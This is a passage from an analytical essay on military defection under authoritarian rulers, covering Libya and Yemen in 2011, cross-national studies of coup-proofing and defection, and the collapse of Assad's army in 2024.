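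Air cover couldn't protect defectors from everyone. On 28 July, unidentified gunmen killed Younis after officials of the rebel council had summoned him to Benghazi. Bell and Witter blame an unknown rebel brigade. Any general still with Gaddafi would have learned that he might survive the core's revenge and then be killed by his new allies. That risk reduces *g*, the expected benefit of defecting.

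### Did the core's counterattack slow the departures?

If the core deterred anyone, defections should have slowed between late February, when it began to retake towns, and 19 March, when foreign aircraft made defecting safer. The available figures weakly suggest that they did, but they come from different people who may not have counted the same things.

Rebel commanders cited by Silverman said the army had lost 6,000 troops by 21 February. *Coup-proofing and Desertion* (Stöver 2021) cites Florence Gaub's estimate of 8,000 defections in the whole first month, mainly in the east. Together, these figures imply only about 2,000 departures in the following three weeks, or fewer than 700 a week. Gaub also estimated that only 10,000 to 20,000 of the army's more than 50,000 soldiers remained by June. The army would then have shrunk by at least 2,000 a week after the air campaign began.

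We would expect this pattern if the core's advance had frightened soldiers into staying and air power had then removed that fear. But the early slowdown may only mean that most eastern soldiers who wanted to leave had already left. The later losses include men killed or wounded in the bombing and fighting. If the total of 50,000 includes 25,000 reserves, as Crisis Group's figures suggest, some of the missing soldiers may never have reported for duty.

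Silverman's own estimates leave open the possibility that defections did not slow. He thinks between 10,000 and 20,000 soldiers had left before the intervention, and his upper figure assumes a steady 5,000 a week. The rebel commanders who supplied most of the underlying numbers had reason to inflate them.

The first month is still the best period for judging the core. Silverman limits his comparison of Libya and Syria to that month because a bombing campaign can change anyone's allegiance. Most of Libya's top commanders and elite units stayed loyal that month, but its regular army lost about as large a share of its men in the first week as Syria's lost in roughly a year. Foreign intervention was not yet a serious prospect that week, so the hope of air cover can't explain why the army broke up so quickly.

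Later departures are weak evidence of the core's effect. A soldier who left in May may have decided that the 32nd Brigade could no longer catch him, or that the regime would lose whatever the brigade did. By the end of May, rebel commanders were claiming 40,000 departures. If that figure was roughly right, the 10,000 men who remained would have been about as many as the elite units had at the start. Silverman quotes the analyst Shashank Joshi, who likewise described an army that shrank over eight months to a remnant of loyal, family-led units.

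It is also unclear whether recapturing Benghazi would have stopped the cascade. The regime had the advantage in the desert, where its artillery and tanks could outrange lightly armed rebels, but the city of Misrata had resisted it for almost two weeks before the air strikes began. Benghazi was larger and much farther from Gaddafi's bases. His forces might have entered it and then needed most of the core to hold it, leaving fewer troops to threaten anyone else.

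### Yemen's rival division

In Yemen, Saleh's son Ahmed Ali commanded the Republican Guard, the core of the loyalist forces. General Ali Mohsen, for decades one of the most powerful men in Saleh's ruling network, commanded the First Armoured Division. Both forces had major bases in and around the capital, Sanaa, so if the division changed sides, the Guard could reach it without crossing a desert.

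Mohsen stayed with Saleh at the start of the uprising, when its outcome was most uncertain, but joined the opposition in March 2011. Members of his division and other soldiers followed. Albrecht, in The Washington Post, explains that defection became more attractive to Mohsen as demonstrations continued and he considered how far Saleh had marginalised him. He also thought the president's son would probably inherit power soon.

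Even if the regime survived, Mohsen could expect to lose influence under Ahmed Ali. The son's position helped make the Guard dependable, but it also gave Mohsen, the other general Saleh most needed to keep, less reason to stay loyal. The ruling network had split over who would control it next, and that split can explain Mohsen's defection without sectarian feeling or sympathy with the protesters.

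Mohsen's soldiers faced a different choice from his. Albrecht attributes their obedience to Mohsen paying their salaries directly. A soldier who stayed with Saleh when his general left risked losing his pay, while one who followed kept both his pay and the protection of a large armed unit. A soldier who followed also didn't have to persuade his comrades one by one, as a Syrian conscript planning to desert would have, because the order came from above. In the threshold model, this amounts to a group of units that all defect after a single defection, provided it is Mohsen's.

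Saleh could have tried to destroy the division, but an attacker loses far more soldiers fighting a force of similar strength than punishing a garrison. The engineer Frederick Lanchester's model of combat gives a rough estimate of these losses. It assumes that each side inflicts losses in proportion to its own current strength. If two equally well-equipped sides start with *A* and *B* soldiers and *A* is larger, the winner has √(*A*² − *B*²) soldiers left when the loser has none.

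A core of 10,000 that fights 3,000 defectors to the end would therefore keep about 9,500 men. Against 9,000 defectors it would keep only about 4,400, and a little bad luck could make it lose. These figures are not estimates of the Yemeni forces, and real units usually stop fighting well before the last man. But they suggest why a ruler might hesitate to attack a force nearly equal to his own, since he could win and still have too few loyal troops to protect himself from everyone else.

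The defectors had the same reason for caution. They faced loyalist troops mainly under Ahmed Ali, and the crisis continued until the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional organisation of Gulf monarchies, brokered a deal for Saleh's departure. Albrecht's account supports the view that neither side could impose its terms, although it doesn't show whether the two sides were evenly matched or merely unwilling to risk an all-out battle in the capital.

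Saleh's remaining forces may have helped him to negotiate, because a president with a large loyal guard is harder to throw out and can ask for something in return for resigning. Gaddafi had loyal troops too, but the rebels and their NATO backers demanded his departure before any talks. In May 2011 his government accepted an African Union plan, but NATO and the rebels rejected it. Crisis Group warned that insisting on both his exit and an international trial would virtually ensure that he fought to the end.

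### The four outcomes in Libya and Yemen

| Question | Libya | Yemen |
|---|---|---|
| Did the core itself stay loyal? | Mostly, but some security forces in the east defected | The forces under Saleh's son mostly did; Mohsen's division did not |
| Did fewer individuals leave other units? | Perhaps for a few weeks before the air strikes; not over the whole war | Unclear, because the known departures were mainly collective |
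| Did whole units stop changing sides? | Not in the east; unclear in the west | No |
| Did the regime survive? | No | Saleh had to leave under a negotiated deal |

The answer to the first question for Yemen depends on whether Mohsen's division belonged to the core. Saleh had relied on Mohsen for most of his rule, so an observer ten years earlier might have counted the division as core. By 2011 Saleh was preparing to hand power to his son, and the Guard was the force he trusted. Counting the division with the regular forces makes the core look more loyal, but only because it leaves out an ally who had already become a rival.

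Gaddafi's core could probably have beaten any single regular unit, but it couldn't reach the eastern ones in time, and when it finally approached Benghazi, foreign aircraft protected them. Saleh's core was already in the same city as the unit that defected, but that unit was too strong to punish easily. Tripoli is the best evidence that a core can deter defection when it is both nearby and dominant. However, the core's troops also frightened civilians there, so the city's soldiers met fewer crowds that might have tempted them to defect.

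A ruler who fears coups has trouble arranging his forces so that the core can credibly threaten defecting units everywhere. Gaddafi denied his regular army resources, which kept its units weak enough for the core to defeat but left distant towns in the hands of soldiers he couldn't rely on. Saleh had two powerful forces in his capital. Because both were strong, each could help protect him from a coup by the other, but neither could easily punish the other for defecting.

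## How a favoured core can provoke defection: grievances and cross-national evidence

Gaddafi kept his regular army weak enough for his sons' brigades to beat, which also gave regular soldiers reasons to leave. They had worse weapons and fewer prospects than the men in the brigades, and they could see that such a weak army might lose. Several political scientists think this happens in many countries, and that a favoured core can therefore cause defection as well as deter it. They disagree about whether any division of the armed forces does this damage, or only division motivated by fear of a coup.

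### What favouritism does to the other soldiers

When a ruler favours his guard and his relatives, he leaves less money and fewer commands for the rest of the army. Dworschak writes that rulers who fear a coup also tend to promote officers for their family, religion or ethnic group rather than their ability. They discourage joint training too, since it would help plotters in different units to coordinate. These precautions make a coup harder, but they leave the army worse at fighting and frustrate many of its members.

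Separate commands can also make soldiers harder to watch. Nervous rulers often move senior officers around so that none builds a following, and a new commander presumably knows little about which of his subordinates might leave.

The earlier formula for a soldier's choice shows how these effects add up. He stays as long as *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *p* is the regime's chance of survival, *a* is what he gains by having stayed if it survives, and *b* is what he gains by having left if it falls. Suppose *b* is 10 and *a* is also 10, with 6 for pay and prospects and 4 for the punishment he avoids. The ruler then makes three changes, one after another:

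| Situation | *a* | Cut-off | *p* | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | stays |
| Pay and promotions go to the core | 7 | 0.59 | 0.70 | stays |
| Supervision also weakens | 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | stays |
| The army also looks likelier to lose | 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | leaves |

With these numbers, the soldier leaves only when he is at once worse off, less closely watched and less confident of winning.

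If the 3 points of pay go to a soldier in the core, his *a* rises from 10 to 13 and his cut-off falls to about 0.43. Giving the pay to the core therefore makes the core more loyal and the rest of the army less loyal.

The numbers are invented, and a ruler can offset the losses by punishing deserters more harshly, as Assad did. We need evidence to tell whether fear or resentment has the larger effect.

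### What Sunni officers in Syria resented

In interviews in southern Turkey in the spring and summer of 2014, Sunni officers who had left the Syrian army described their grievances, including some about money. Lieutenant-Colonel Ahmad Hakim, from the army's academy of military engineering, said that officers from a few well-known families owned villas on the best plots in Alawite villages. Even a general earned no more than about $800 a month, so Hakim concluded that the money was stolen. "They make the money, and we get the deficient equipment," he said.

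His complaint links favouritism to weakness. An officer who thinks his commanders have pocketed the equipment budget has reason to resent them and to doubt that his unit can win.

Others complained about who controlled the army. A special forces colonel blamed the growing bias against Sunnis on an informal network of Alawite commanders around the president, including his brother Maher and the heads of the special forces and air force intelligence. A brigadier said the armed forces had been a national institution until the Baath Party's 1963 coup turned them into a party militia, which Hafez al-Assad then turned into a "family business" when he took power in 1970. An officer who sees the army this way can feel he owes the ruler nothing and still be proud of being a soldier.

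The officers also helped to identify the religious affiliation of 81 men who had held the most senior posts under Bashar al-Assad, including the commanders of the Republican Guard and the Fourth Division. They inferred this mainly from each man's home region and name. An officer from Rastan, for example, was probably Sunni, and one from Latakia probably Alawite. The list can document who reached the top, but it can't show that Sunni officers defected because they had failed to get there.

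The interviews are similarly limited because they included only people who had already left. Sunni officers who stayed might have described the same villas and commanders. If officers had resented Alawite dominance for decades, that resentment can't explain why so many of them acted in 2011 and 2012. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidates are orders to attack civilians and doubts about the regime's survival.

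Many of the defecting officers came from the air force, air defence or the engineering academy rather than from the brigades that did most of the ground fighting. That fits their complaint that the regime kept Sunnis out of important commands. It may also help explain why resentment led many officers but few units to defect, since an academy instructor, for example, has no battalion to take with him.

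The Syrian army was also closely watched. Its security officers answered to regional intelligence headquarters, which reported to Damascus, so they did not depend on the commanders of the units they monitored. Syria's Sunni officers had lost pay and prospects, but supervision had not weakened. These officers left one at a time, whereas in Yemen a general with his own payroll left with his division. Supervision does more than grievance to determine whether soldiers can leave together, though grievance may determine how many want to leave.

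### Tunisia's army under two presidents

Dworschak doubts that dividing the armed forces is harmful in itself. He distinguishes counterbalancing from what he calls differentiation, in which a government sets up several forces to do different jobs. One force might prepare for war with a neighbour and another for fighting insurgents. Training and equipping each for its own task makes the forces stronger, and soldiers who expect to win have little reason to join the other side.

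His example is Tunisia. Under President Habib Bourguiba the army was well funded, and its three brigades could train together. The interior ministry had its own large force for dealing with unrest and called on the army only when that force could not cope, as in 1978 and 1984. Soldiers resented the work, but there were no reports of insubordination.

Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. When mass protests began in the winter of 2010–11, the government deployed units that lacked the training and resources to face large crowds. According to Dworschak, these units defected, and others then joined them or did nothing. Tunisia had an army and a separate interior ministry force under both presidents, so the number of forces can't explain why soldiers obeyed in 1984 but not in 2011.

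The comparison is useful because it holds the country constant, but much else had changed in 27 years. The crowds of 2011 called for the president to go, and they succeeded within weeks. Even a well-equipped army might have refused to save him. "Defected" may also be the wrong word, since soldiers who do nothing have not joined the opposition.

After the riots of 1984, Bourguiba's government reorganised the security forces to make them more efficient, which Dworschak says set the stage for Ben Ali's coup against him in 1987.

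### Dahl and Lutscher: more forces, more defection

The statistical work began with a simple comparison in Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016), which reports that security forces are more likely to defect in regimes that used a broad set of coup-proofing methods. This would help explain why governments that look extremely stable can collapse quickly when a nonviolent uprising begins. The precautions that made them look stable, by preventing coups for years, would also have made their soldiers more willing to defect.

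Dworschak, who replicated Dahl's analysis, describes it as a finding about counterbalancing specifically. He says Dahl attributes the extra defections to grievances and poor monitoring. But rulers who create rival forces often also stack them, rotate their officers and limit their training. If these measures increase together, a correlation with defection can't show which one matters. A loyal guard might even reduce defection while the other measures increase it by more.

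Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better*, found that defection in nonviolent uprisings between 1975 and 2006 was least likely where a country had around two effective armed organisations. It was more likely where the forces were either hardly divided or highly divided.

The explanation depends on who would fight a force that defects. If there is only one army, nobody can stop it. If there are two forces, each must expect to fight the other if it defects. With five or six, each can hope that another will do the fighting, so the threat to defectors is less credible and some force defects.

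A tiny force adds little to the "effective" number of forces. The usual formula is 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each force's share of all personnel. Two equal forces count as 2, but an army with 90 percent of the personnel and a guard with 10 percent count as only 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. On a measure like this, most of the guards in this history would leave a country's forces close to undivided, the range where Lutscher finds more defection.

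Yemen's arrangement, with two strong forces in the capital, is the closest to the favourable middle. One of those forces changed sides in 2011, five years after the data end. A single exception doesn't refute a finding about probabilities. But Saleh's two forces were dangerous to each other partly because their commanders were rivals for the succession, which a count of organisations doesn't show.

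### Dworschak's index

Dworschak wanted a measure that would separate specialised forces from rival ones. For each country and year, he counted the forces able to fight on land, such as the army, marines, border police and other paramilitaries. He then calculated

2√*j* + Σ*s*²

where *j* is the number of forces and *s* is each one's share of all personnel. A country with a single force scores 2 + 1 = 3. With two forces, 2√*j* is about 2.83, and the rest depends on their sizes:

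- A 90/10 split gives 2.83 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 3.65.
- A 50/50 split gives 2.83 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.33.

The unequal pair scores higher, unlike in a normal counterbalancing index. Dworschak reasons that a small force could not credibly fight a much larger one, so the government probably created it for a special task.

He applied the index to 928 campaign-years (one opposition campaign in one year) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. The outcome is whether any part of the security forces switched sides and openly supported the campaign that year. This happened in 22 percent of the campaign-years for which the source data recorded an outcome.

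The model is a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of defection. Dworschak let the effect of the index depend on a country's coup risk, a score built from the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and recent coups. The estimated slope is

−0.581 + 0.227 × coup risk

A negative slope means that a higher index goes with less defection. The slope is negative when coup risk is below about 2.6 (0.581/0.227) and positive above that. Coup risk in the data runs from −4.5 to 7.7, with a median of −0.32, so the slope is negative for at least half of the observations.

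Dworschak illustrates the result at two extremes of coup risk. At −4, the slope is about −1.49, and the predicted probability of defection falls from 76 percent when the index is 3 to 14 percent when it is 5. At 7, the slope is about +1.01. In the model, the slope has a 98 percent probability of being negative at the low extreme, but only an 83 percent probability of being positive at the high one. The evidence that divided forces make defection more likely in coup-prone countries is therefore weaker than the evidence that they make it less likely where coup risk is low.

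An index of 5 represents far more than an army with a guard. Two forces can never score above 3.83 and four can never reach 5, so a country needs at least five. One combination that works is a main army with 71 percent of the personnel and four smaller forces that share the rest. Using the published coefficients and the 76 percent starting point, one can work out roughly what the model predicts for simpler arrangements:

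| Armed forces | Index | Coup risk −4 | Coup risk 0 | Coup risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One force | 3.00 | 76% | 38% | 3% |
| Two forces, 50/50 | 3.33 | 66% | 34% | 5% |
| Two forces, 90/10 | 3.65 | 55% | 30% | 6% |
| Five forces, one of them large | 5.00 | 14% | 16% | 21% |

At an ordinary coup risk of about 0, adding a guard with a tenth of the personnel lowers predicted defection from 38 to 30 percent. In a very coup-prone country, the same guard raises predicted defection from 3 to 6 percent. Both changes are small next to the headline fall from 76 to 14 percent.

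The top row of the table also looks odd. A country with one undivided army has a 76 percent chance of defection if coups are very unlikely and a 3 percent chance if they are very likely. Dworschak's theory does not obviously explain this gap. Both figures lie near the edges of the data, where there are probably few campaigns, so the direction of the slopes is more reliable than the percentages.

### Why the positive slope is not the effect of counterbalancing

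Dworschak thinks the direction of the result in the last column fits what Dahl and Lutscher found, but he doesn't treat it as proof that counterbalancing causes defection. He built his index to measure something else, and it is higher when forces are unequal, whereas a counterbalancing index is higher when they are equal. The two indices still have a correlation of 0.54 because both rise with the number of forces. In a coup-prone country a high score may therefore reflect counterbalancing, but the size of the slope doesn't measure the effect of counterbalancing.

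His caution matters especially for loyal cores, because the index alone can't distinguish a small guard meant to stop coups, such as Iraq's Republican Guard in 1980, from a small counterinsurgency force. In either case, a small elite unit beside a large army counts as a sign of specialisation.

Coup risk is supposed to distinguish forces divided as a counterweight from those divided for other reasons, and in some cases it does. India has more parallel forces than any other country in the data but low coup risk. It faced several opposition campaigns in the 1990s with no recorded defections, though a model that treated all division as counterbalancing would have predicted a high risk of defection. But coup risk describes a country's circumstances, not why a ruler created a particular force. Dworschak also mentions research by Sudduth that found less counterbalancing where coup risk was higher,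 perhaps because a ruler in real danger is afraid to provoke his officers. If so, high coup risk is a poor sign that division is meant as a counterweight.

For more than a third of the campaign-years (336 of 928), the source has no information on whether anyone defected, so the model estimated those outcomes along with its other unknowns. Dworschak also ran the model once without those campaign-years and once without India, which supplies all of the highest index values. The results held in both versions, though they were slightly weaker without India.

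Most countries rarely changed the number of their forces, so he could not compare each country with itself over time. The estimates mainly reflect differences between countries, including some that no control variable captures. He calls this a rather weak way to identify causes and recommends studies of individual cases.

Among the control variables, higher military spending went with less defection, which supports the idea that neglecting an army is dangerous. Campaigns with external support had about four times the odds of defection (*e*^1.431 ≈ 4.2), other things being equal. This fits Libya, where foreign aircraft protected soldiers who had changed sides, although outsiders may also prefer to back campaigns that are already winning soldiers over. External support for the regime made no clear difference.

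### The danger of building a core

A ruler may face the most resistance when he starts to favour a group. *The Ethnic Army and the State*, which uses original data on African military history and ethnic politics, finds that leaders provoke violent resistance from officers when they try to build an ethnic army or dismantle one that a predecessor built. Officers who are about to lose their careers have a motive to resist and still command troops. Once the ruler has pushed them out, they may resent him just as much, but they have less power to act.

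The resistance in that study consisted of coup attempts, so the study is only indirect evidence about defection. But its finding resembles the pattern for foreign recruits, where the risk of mutiny rose when governments began to hire them. Allen and Brooks note that researchers have linked stacking both to coups and to their absence. Timing could reconcile those findings if stacking raises the risk of a coup while a ruler is doing it and lowers the risk afterwards.

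It would also help explain how Syria and Libya could have favoured cores for decades before their armies began to break up. An established core gives other soldiers a lasting grievance, which they can act on when an uprising begins. *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* predicts that the soldiers who defect will mostly belong to the excluded group. A ruler who has already given the important commands to his own group may be able to withstand those defections.

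Some rulers may knowingly accept a greater risk of rebellion to reduce the risk of a coup. Powell (2014) argues in *Trading coups for civil war* that African leaders who fear coups weaken their own armies to stay in office, and so exchange one risk for the other. African states with more counterweights to the regular army faced a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. A rebellion in a distant province usually threatens a president less than a coup in the capital does, so the exchange can be rational for him even when it is disastrous for the country. However, Powell measures civil conflict rather than defection, and a weak army could invite rebellion even if every soldier stayed loyal.

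### Refusing to shoot is different from joining the rebels

Much of this research asks only whether security forces defected. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that this hides important differences. They separate several forms of disloyalty and compare how often each appears in nonviolent and violent campaigns:

| More likely in nonviolent campaigns | More likely in violent campaigns |
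|---|---|
| Shirking | Desertion |
| Openly supporting the opposition or criticising the regime | Switching sides |
| Withdrawing support from the regime | |

Nonviolent campaigns are also more likely to bring about large-scale shifts in loyalty, but only of the kinds in the left-hand column.

Dahl and colleagues explain the pattern by the burdens and risks soldiers face in repressing people, fighting and leaving. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd is in little danger, but he may hate the thought of shooting. He can hang back without leaving his unit. In a civil war, staying may get him killed, and he can join an armed force on the other side.

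If that is right, rulers need different things from a core in different crises. Against peaceful crowds, the main problem is soldiers who do nothing, and a core helps if it can suppress the protests in their place, as Bahrain's security forces did. When the opponents are armed rebels, the main problem is soldiers who leave, and the core has to catch or deter them. Favouritism may also matter differently, because a resentful soldier can shirk at little risk almost anywhere but can change sides only if he can reach the rebels and trusts them.

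The distinction also limits how far the earlier results apply. Lutscher studied only nonviolent uprisings, so the finding that having two forces is safest may not hold in a civil war. Dworschak analysed violent and nonviolent campaigns separately and got similar results, but his outcome measure counts only soldiers who changed sides.

### What a count of forces leaves out

Lutscher and Dworschak use measures of the number and size of a state's armed organisations, which do not show whom those organisations recruit. Several of the cores in this history were not separate organisations. Syria's Fourth Division and special forces belonged to the army, and Bahrain's foreign recruits served in the regular Defence Force. Filling the Syrian units or the Bahraini force with loyal men would not change the number of organisations, so the index would stay the same.

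The score also leaves out where units are stationed. Two countries whose guards each make up a tenth of all personnel both score 3.65, even if one keeps its guard around the palace and the other attaches guard companies to regiments of doubtful loyalty. The guard would be watching conscripts in the provinces only in the second country. Gaddafi's best brigades could threaten a garrison in Zawiyah far more easily than one in Benghazi, and no single figure for Libya as a whole can reflect that difference.

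The outcome is equally coarse. Dworschak's yes-or-no variable has the same value whether a few policemen join the protesters or an entire division does. Syria in 2012 and Yemen in 2011 could be coded alike, although Syria's army kept nearly all of its units and Yemen's split. The variable doesn't measure how much of his army a ruler loses, which is often what matters to him.

Neither study's data go beyond 2006, so they exclude the Arab uprisings, and the relationships may have changed since then. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) finds that for most of the twentieth century mass mobilisation made leaders more likely to lose office, but that the link became statistically indistinguishable from zero after 2010. Rulers may have become better at keeping their security forces loyal, though there are other possible explanations. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns,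 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer dataset that includes the first years of the Arab uprisings.

Adding more years to annual data would not show the order of events within each year. Benghazi's garrison fell five days after protests began, and the government lost and retook Zawiyah within a few weeks. In annual data, a unit that defected before the core arrived looks the same as one that defected because the core had attacked its neighbours. To tell deterrence from provocation, researchers would need to know, for each wavering unit, where the nearest loyal troops were that week, what the unit's soldiers thought of them, and whether the unit had already received an order to shoot.

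## How long the loyalty lasts: Syria's collapse in 2024 and Sudan's turn against Bashir

The Assad regime collapsed in twelve days, from 27 November to 8 December 2024. The collapse appears as a single event in annual data, but soldiers have since described many of those days in enough detail to trace parts of Assad's core from town to town. That core had held together for more than thirteen years before the collapse. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir had ruled for almost thirty years when his own generals removed him in April 2019.

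A loyalist core that has held for years can still fail in three ways. Casualties and neglect can wear it down, its soldiers can stop fighting because they expect to lose, or its commander can decide he would do better without the ruler. The first two happened together in Syria, and the third happened in Sudan.

### What the war did to Assad's core

Nearly 800 Syrian army officers of the rank of lieutenant colonel or above died between March 2011 and December 2013, about 23 a month, according to *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, an analysis of the regime's own announcements by the research blog Syria Revisited. Many of them had commanded units at the front. From 2018, Russian advisers had senior officers command from the rear, which saved officers' lives but left soldiers at the front without their senior commanders. When rebels attacked west of Aleppo in 2024, no regiment or brigade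 commander on that front died in the first three days.

The Fourth Division replaced its losses with whomever it could get. Alghadawi (2021), in *The Fourth Division*, says that Alawites made up about 95 percent of its officers and regular soldiers, more than former officers had estimated early in the war. But its security bureau had taken on some 15,000 recruits, mostly men wanted for crimes and army deserters, whom the division had once helped to punish. The regime dropped the charges against these recruits if they fought. The division's men collected money at checkpoints. Officers elsewhere in the army called it "the thief of victories" because it took credit for battles that Iranian-backed militias had won.

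Inflation destroyed the value of soldiers' pay. *Demoralised and abandoned by allies*, a Reuters investigation by Gebeily, Al-Khalidi and colleagues, cites a conscript near Idlib who said he earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food because others had pillaged the rations. A lieutenant in the Fourth Division said in The Telegraph's *The implosion of Assad's army, told by those who dropped their weapons* that he earned $30. If his pay was typical, officers in the core units no longer earned more than ordinary conscripts.

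Soldiers with money bribed their commanders to let them go home on more or less permanent leave, a practice called *tayfish*, which left less leave for the men who stayed. The conscript's outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three. In effect, officers were selling permission to desert, and because the absent men were still listed as serving, the army looked much larger than it was.

Syria's elite units were also short of men and weapons. In New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*, an Alawite soldier says that his Republican Guard brigade, the 101st, had shrunk from about a thousand men to less than half that by September 2024 because soldiers who went on leave did not come back. A colonel in the 25th Division, an elite, Russian-trained force, told The Telegraph that his unit's inventory listed 2,500 rifles but that it had fewer than 200, most of them broken.

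The government added to the shortage by cutting troops to create a smaller, volunteer army. Between 2023 and May 2024 it discharged nearly 25,000 reservists and let as many as 3,000 officers leave, according to figures that Syria Revisited cites from the researcher Muhsen al-Mustafa. The cuts were reasonable while the front lines were frozen, as they had been since Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire in March 2020, but they left few experienced soldiers for an emergency.

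### Allies who took over the core's work

The core may have helped Assad most by holding out until foreign allies came to his aid. Balanche (2024) argues in *Alawites Under Threat in Syria?* that Alawite solidarity let the regime hold off the rebellion until Russia intervened in 2015. Iran sent advisers and Shia militias, Hezbollah sent fighters from Lebanon, and Russian aircraft bombed rebel positions.

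Syria's allies gradually took over work that an army normally does itself. Senior Syrian officers and Iraqi militia commanders told Gebeily and colleagues that Iranian advisers and allied militias ran much of the army's operational command. Many of those advisers left in spring 2024, after Israeli air strikes on Damascus, and most of Hezbollah's men left in October to fight Israel in Lebanon. After that, the Syrian command centre worked badly. The Iraqi commanders may have exaggerated their own side's importance, but a Syrian colonel also said the army had relied on Hezbollah to command operations around Aleppo.

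The army had once managed with much less help. For eight days in early 2020, Turkey struck Assad's forces in Idlib from the air while Russia limited its strikes to a few critical areas. More than 400 soldiers died, including everyone in the command room of a Republican Guard brigade, but the lines largely held. Those soldiers had been winning for months, and they could expect Russian aircraft to return in strength, which soldiers in 2024 could not.

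### From Aleppo to Hama

The attackers in 2024 were a coalition led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that controlled Idlib. The regime expected the attack, and troops around Aleppo had been on alert for a week or more. By the time it came on 27 November, they were hungry and short of sleep.

The main force in their way was the 30th Division, which the regime had formed in 2017 from army and militia units and placed under the Republican Guard. Despite the Guard's name, it was more like an ordinary garrison than like the brigades around the palace. Soldiers had complained for months on Facebook pages about its commanders' theft and extortion. On the first day, someone claimed on one of these pages that three of the division's regiments had fallen in less than an hour and that battalion commanders had fled.

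Syria Revisited's *Those Who Fought and Those Who Fled* reconstructs the fighting from loyalist videos and death notices. A regiment of the 25th Division was in action on the first afternoon, but other reinforcements took more than a day to arrive, and by then the rebels had reached the outskirts of Aleppo. At least one battalion of the Guard's 105th Brigade fought there too, and its commander died on 29 November, the day rebels entered the city. Most of the regime's line in Idlib province collapsed within another day.

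The regime put up its main defence at Hama. A brigade of the Fourth Division began arriving on 1 December and, with the 25th Division and local militias, held the high ground north of the city for several days. Near the end, the regime even sent military intelligence staff to the front. Four brigadier generals died there, so some senior officers did stay with their men. But soldiers told New Lines Magazine that conflicting orders to withdraw and to hold led to a brief clash between Syrian battalions. Hama fell on 5 December.

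The blog counts more than 180 confirmed deaths around Aleppo and more than 130 around Hama, or over 310 in nine days. The army had lost more than that in eight days in 2020 without collapsing. The 2024 count is preliminary, and an army that runs away loses fewer men, but the comparison suggests that casualties alone didn't cause the 2024 collapse.

Almost all the reinforcements came from core units and militias. The command moved no regular units to Aleppo or Hama from other parts of the country. Syria Revisited suggests that the command may have been afraid to send conscripts, many of them Sunni, to a collapsing front. If so, the distrust that had confined regular brigades to their bases in 2012 was still shaping the war twelve years later, when the core units were far weaker. Alternatively, the headquarters may no longer have been able to organise such a move.

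### Damascus without its guards

The units that had existed to protect the capital barely fought for it:

| Core unit | In the north | Around Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Guard, 105th Brigade | At least one battalion fought at Aleppo | Base empty by the evening of 7 December |
| Republican Guard, 101st Brigade | No known role | Officers and soldiers gone by the morning of 8 December |
| Fourth Division | One brigade fought at Hama | Some troops fell back to defend the city; at least one officer fled on 7 December |

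On 6 December, a document at a Guard brigade's headquarters still proposed checkpoints south-east of Damascus to catch "sleeper cells", according to *"Strategic Redeployment" or Retreat?* (2025) by Daraj, a Lebanese media outlet. Daraj also reports that officers and soldiers then left the 105th Brigade's base one after another, and that civilians who stormed it on the evening of the 7th found nobody there. Rebels reportedly took Daraya that day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, December 7, 2024* (2024). The Guard had fought over this suburb repeatedly since 2012.

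A lieutenant in the Fourth Division was ordered to return to the division's headquarters at Qudsaya and prepare to defend the city. He said that no further orders came, and he fled a day before the regime fell. A soldier in the 101st Brigade went to bed after his guard shift ended at 2:30 in the morning, and at six an armed rebel woke him and asked him about Assad.

Assad had left for Moscow by then. He had not even told his brother Maher, the Fourth Division's real commander, who flew by helicopter to Iraq, according to aides whose account EA WorldView summarises. But Assad was still in Damascus at 10:30 on the evening of the 7th, when he spoke to his prime minister by telephone. If Daraj's local sources have the time right, the 105th Brigade abandoned him before he left.

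The analyst Hassan Hassan wrote that Assad had enough loyal troops to defend Damascus for a while and that someone must have decided not to. Sayigh (2024) suggests in *Anatomy of a Military Fall* that senior commanders in the capital may have told Assad they would not fight. No document or witness has confirmed such a decision. One Guard brigade was at half strength and another was losing its men, so there may not have been much of a force left to order into battle.

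### Desertion, defection or a collapse of command

Assad's last prime minister, Mohammed al-Jalali, described a "state of mass desertion" in The National's *Syria's departing PM recounts dramatic final hours before fall of Damascus* (2024). That fits most soldiers' accounts. They changed into civilian clothes and went home, and few joined the rebels.

Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript near Idlib, received a clear order by phone to stand and fight. He put his phone on airplane mode, dropped his rifle and walked south. "I looked back and saw everyone walking behind me," he said. This was a cascade in Granovetter's sense, though the soldiers deserted rather than defected. Khouli's commander was at another post behind the lines, so nobody was there to stop him or to deter the others from following.

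Farther from the front, commanders often left before their men did. A cadet at a military college in Homs told SyriaUntold (*Like the Day of Judgment*, 2025) that students on guard found at 3 a.m. that all the senior leaders had gone. Near Damascus, an air defence commander spent the night of 6 December telephoning superiors who didn't answer. He then told his recruits to hand in their identity cards and go home, so they can hardly be counted as deserters.

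Officers have a motive to say they received no orders, because it excuses their flight. The surviving documents partly contradict them. On 28 November the chief of staff put all units on full combat readiness and told commanders to stay at their posts, and air force intelligence threatened to punish anyone who would not fight. The regime arrested a brigade commander on 1 December for withdrawing without permission. On 5 and 6 December, headquarters was still moving special forces battalions around Homs. The regime was therefore issuing orders for at least the first ten days, though they may not have reached every unit. The officers' accounts of complete silence fit the last two days better.

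Some soldiers did defect, but it is unclear how many. A US official told Gebeily and colleagues that forces were changing sides as well as deserting. Syria Revisited reports that more than 500 soldiers from southern units defected on 6 December, but that figure includes men who surrendered their bases, which is not the same as joining the other side.

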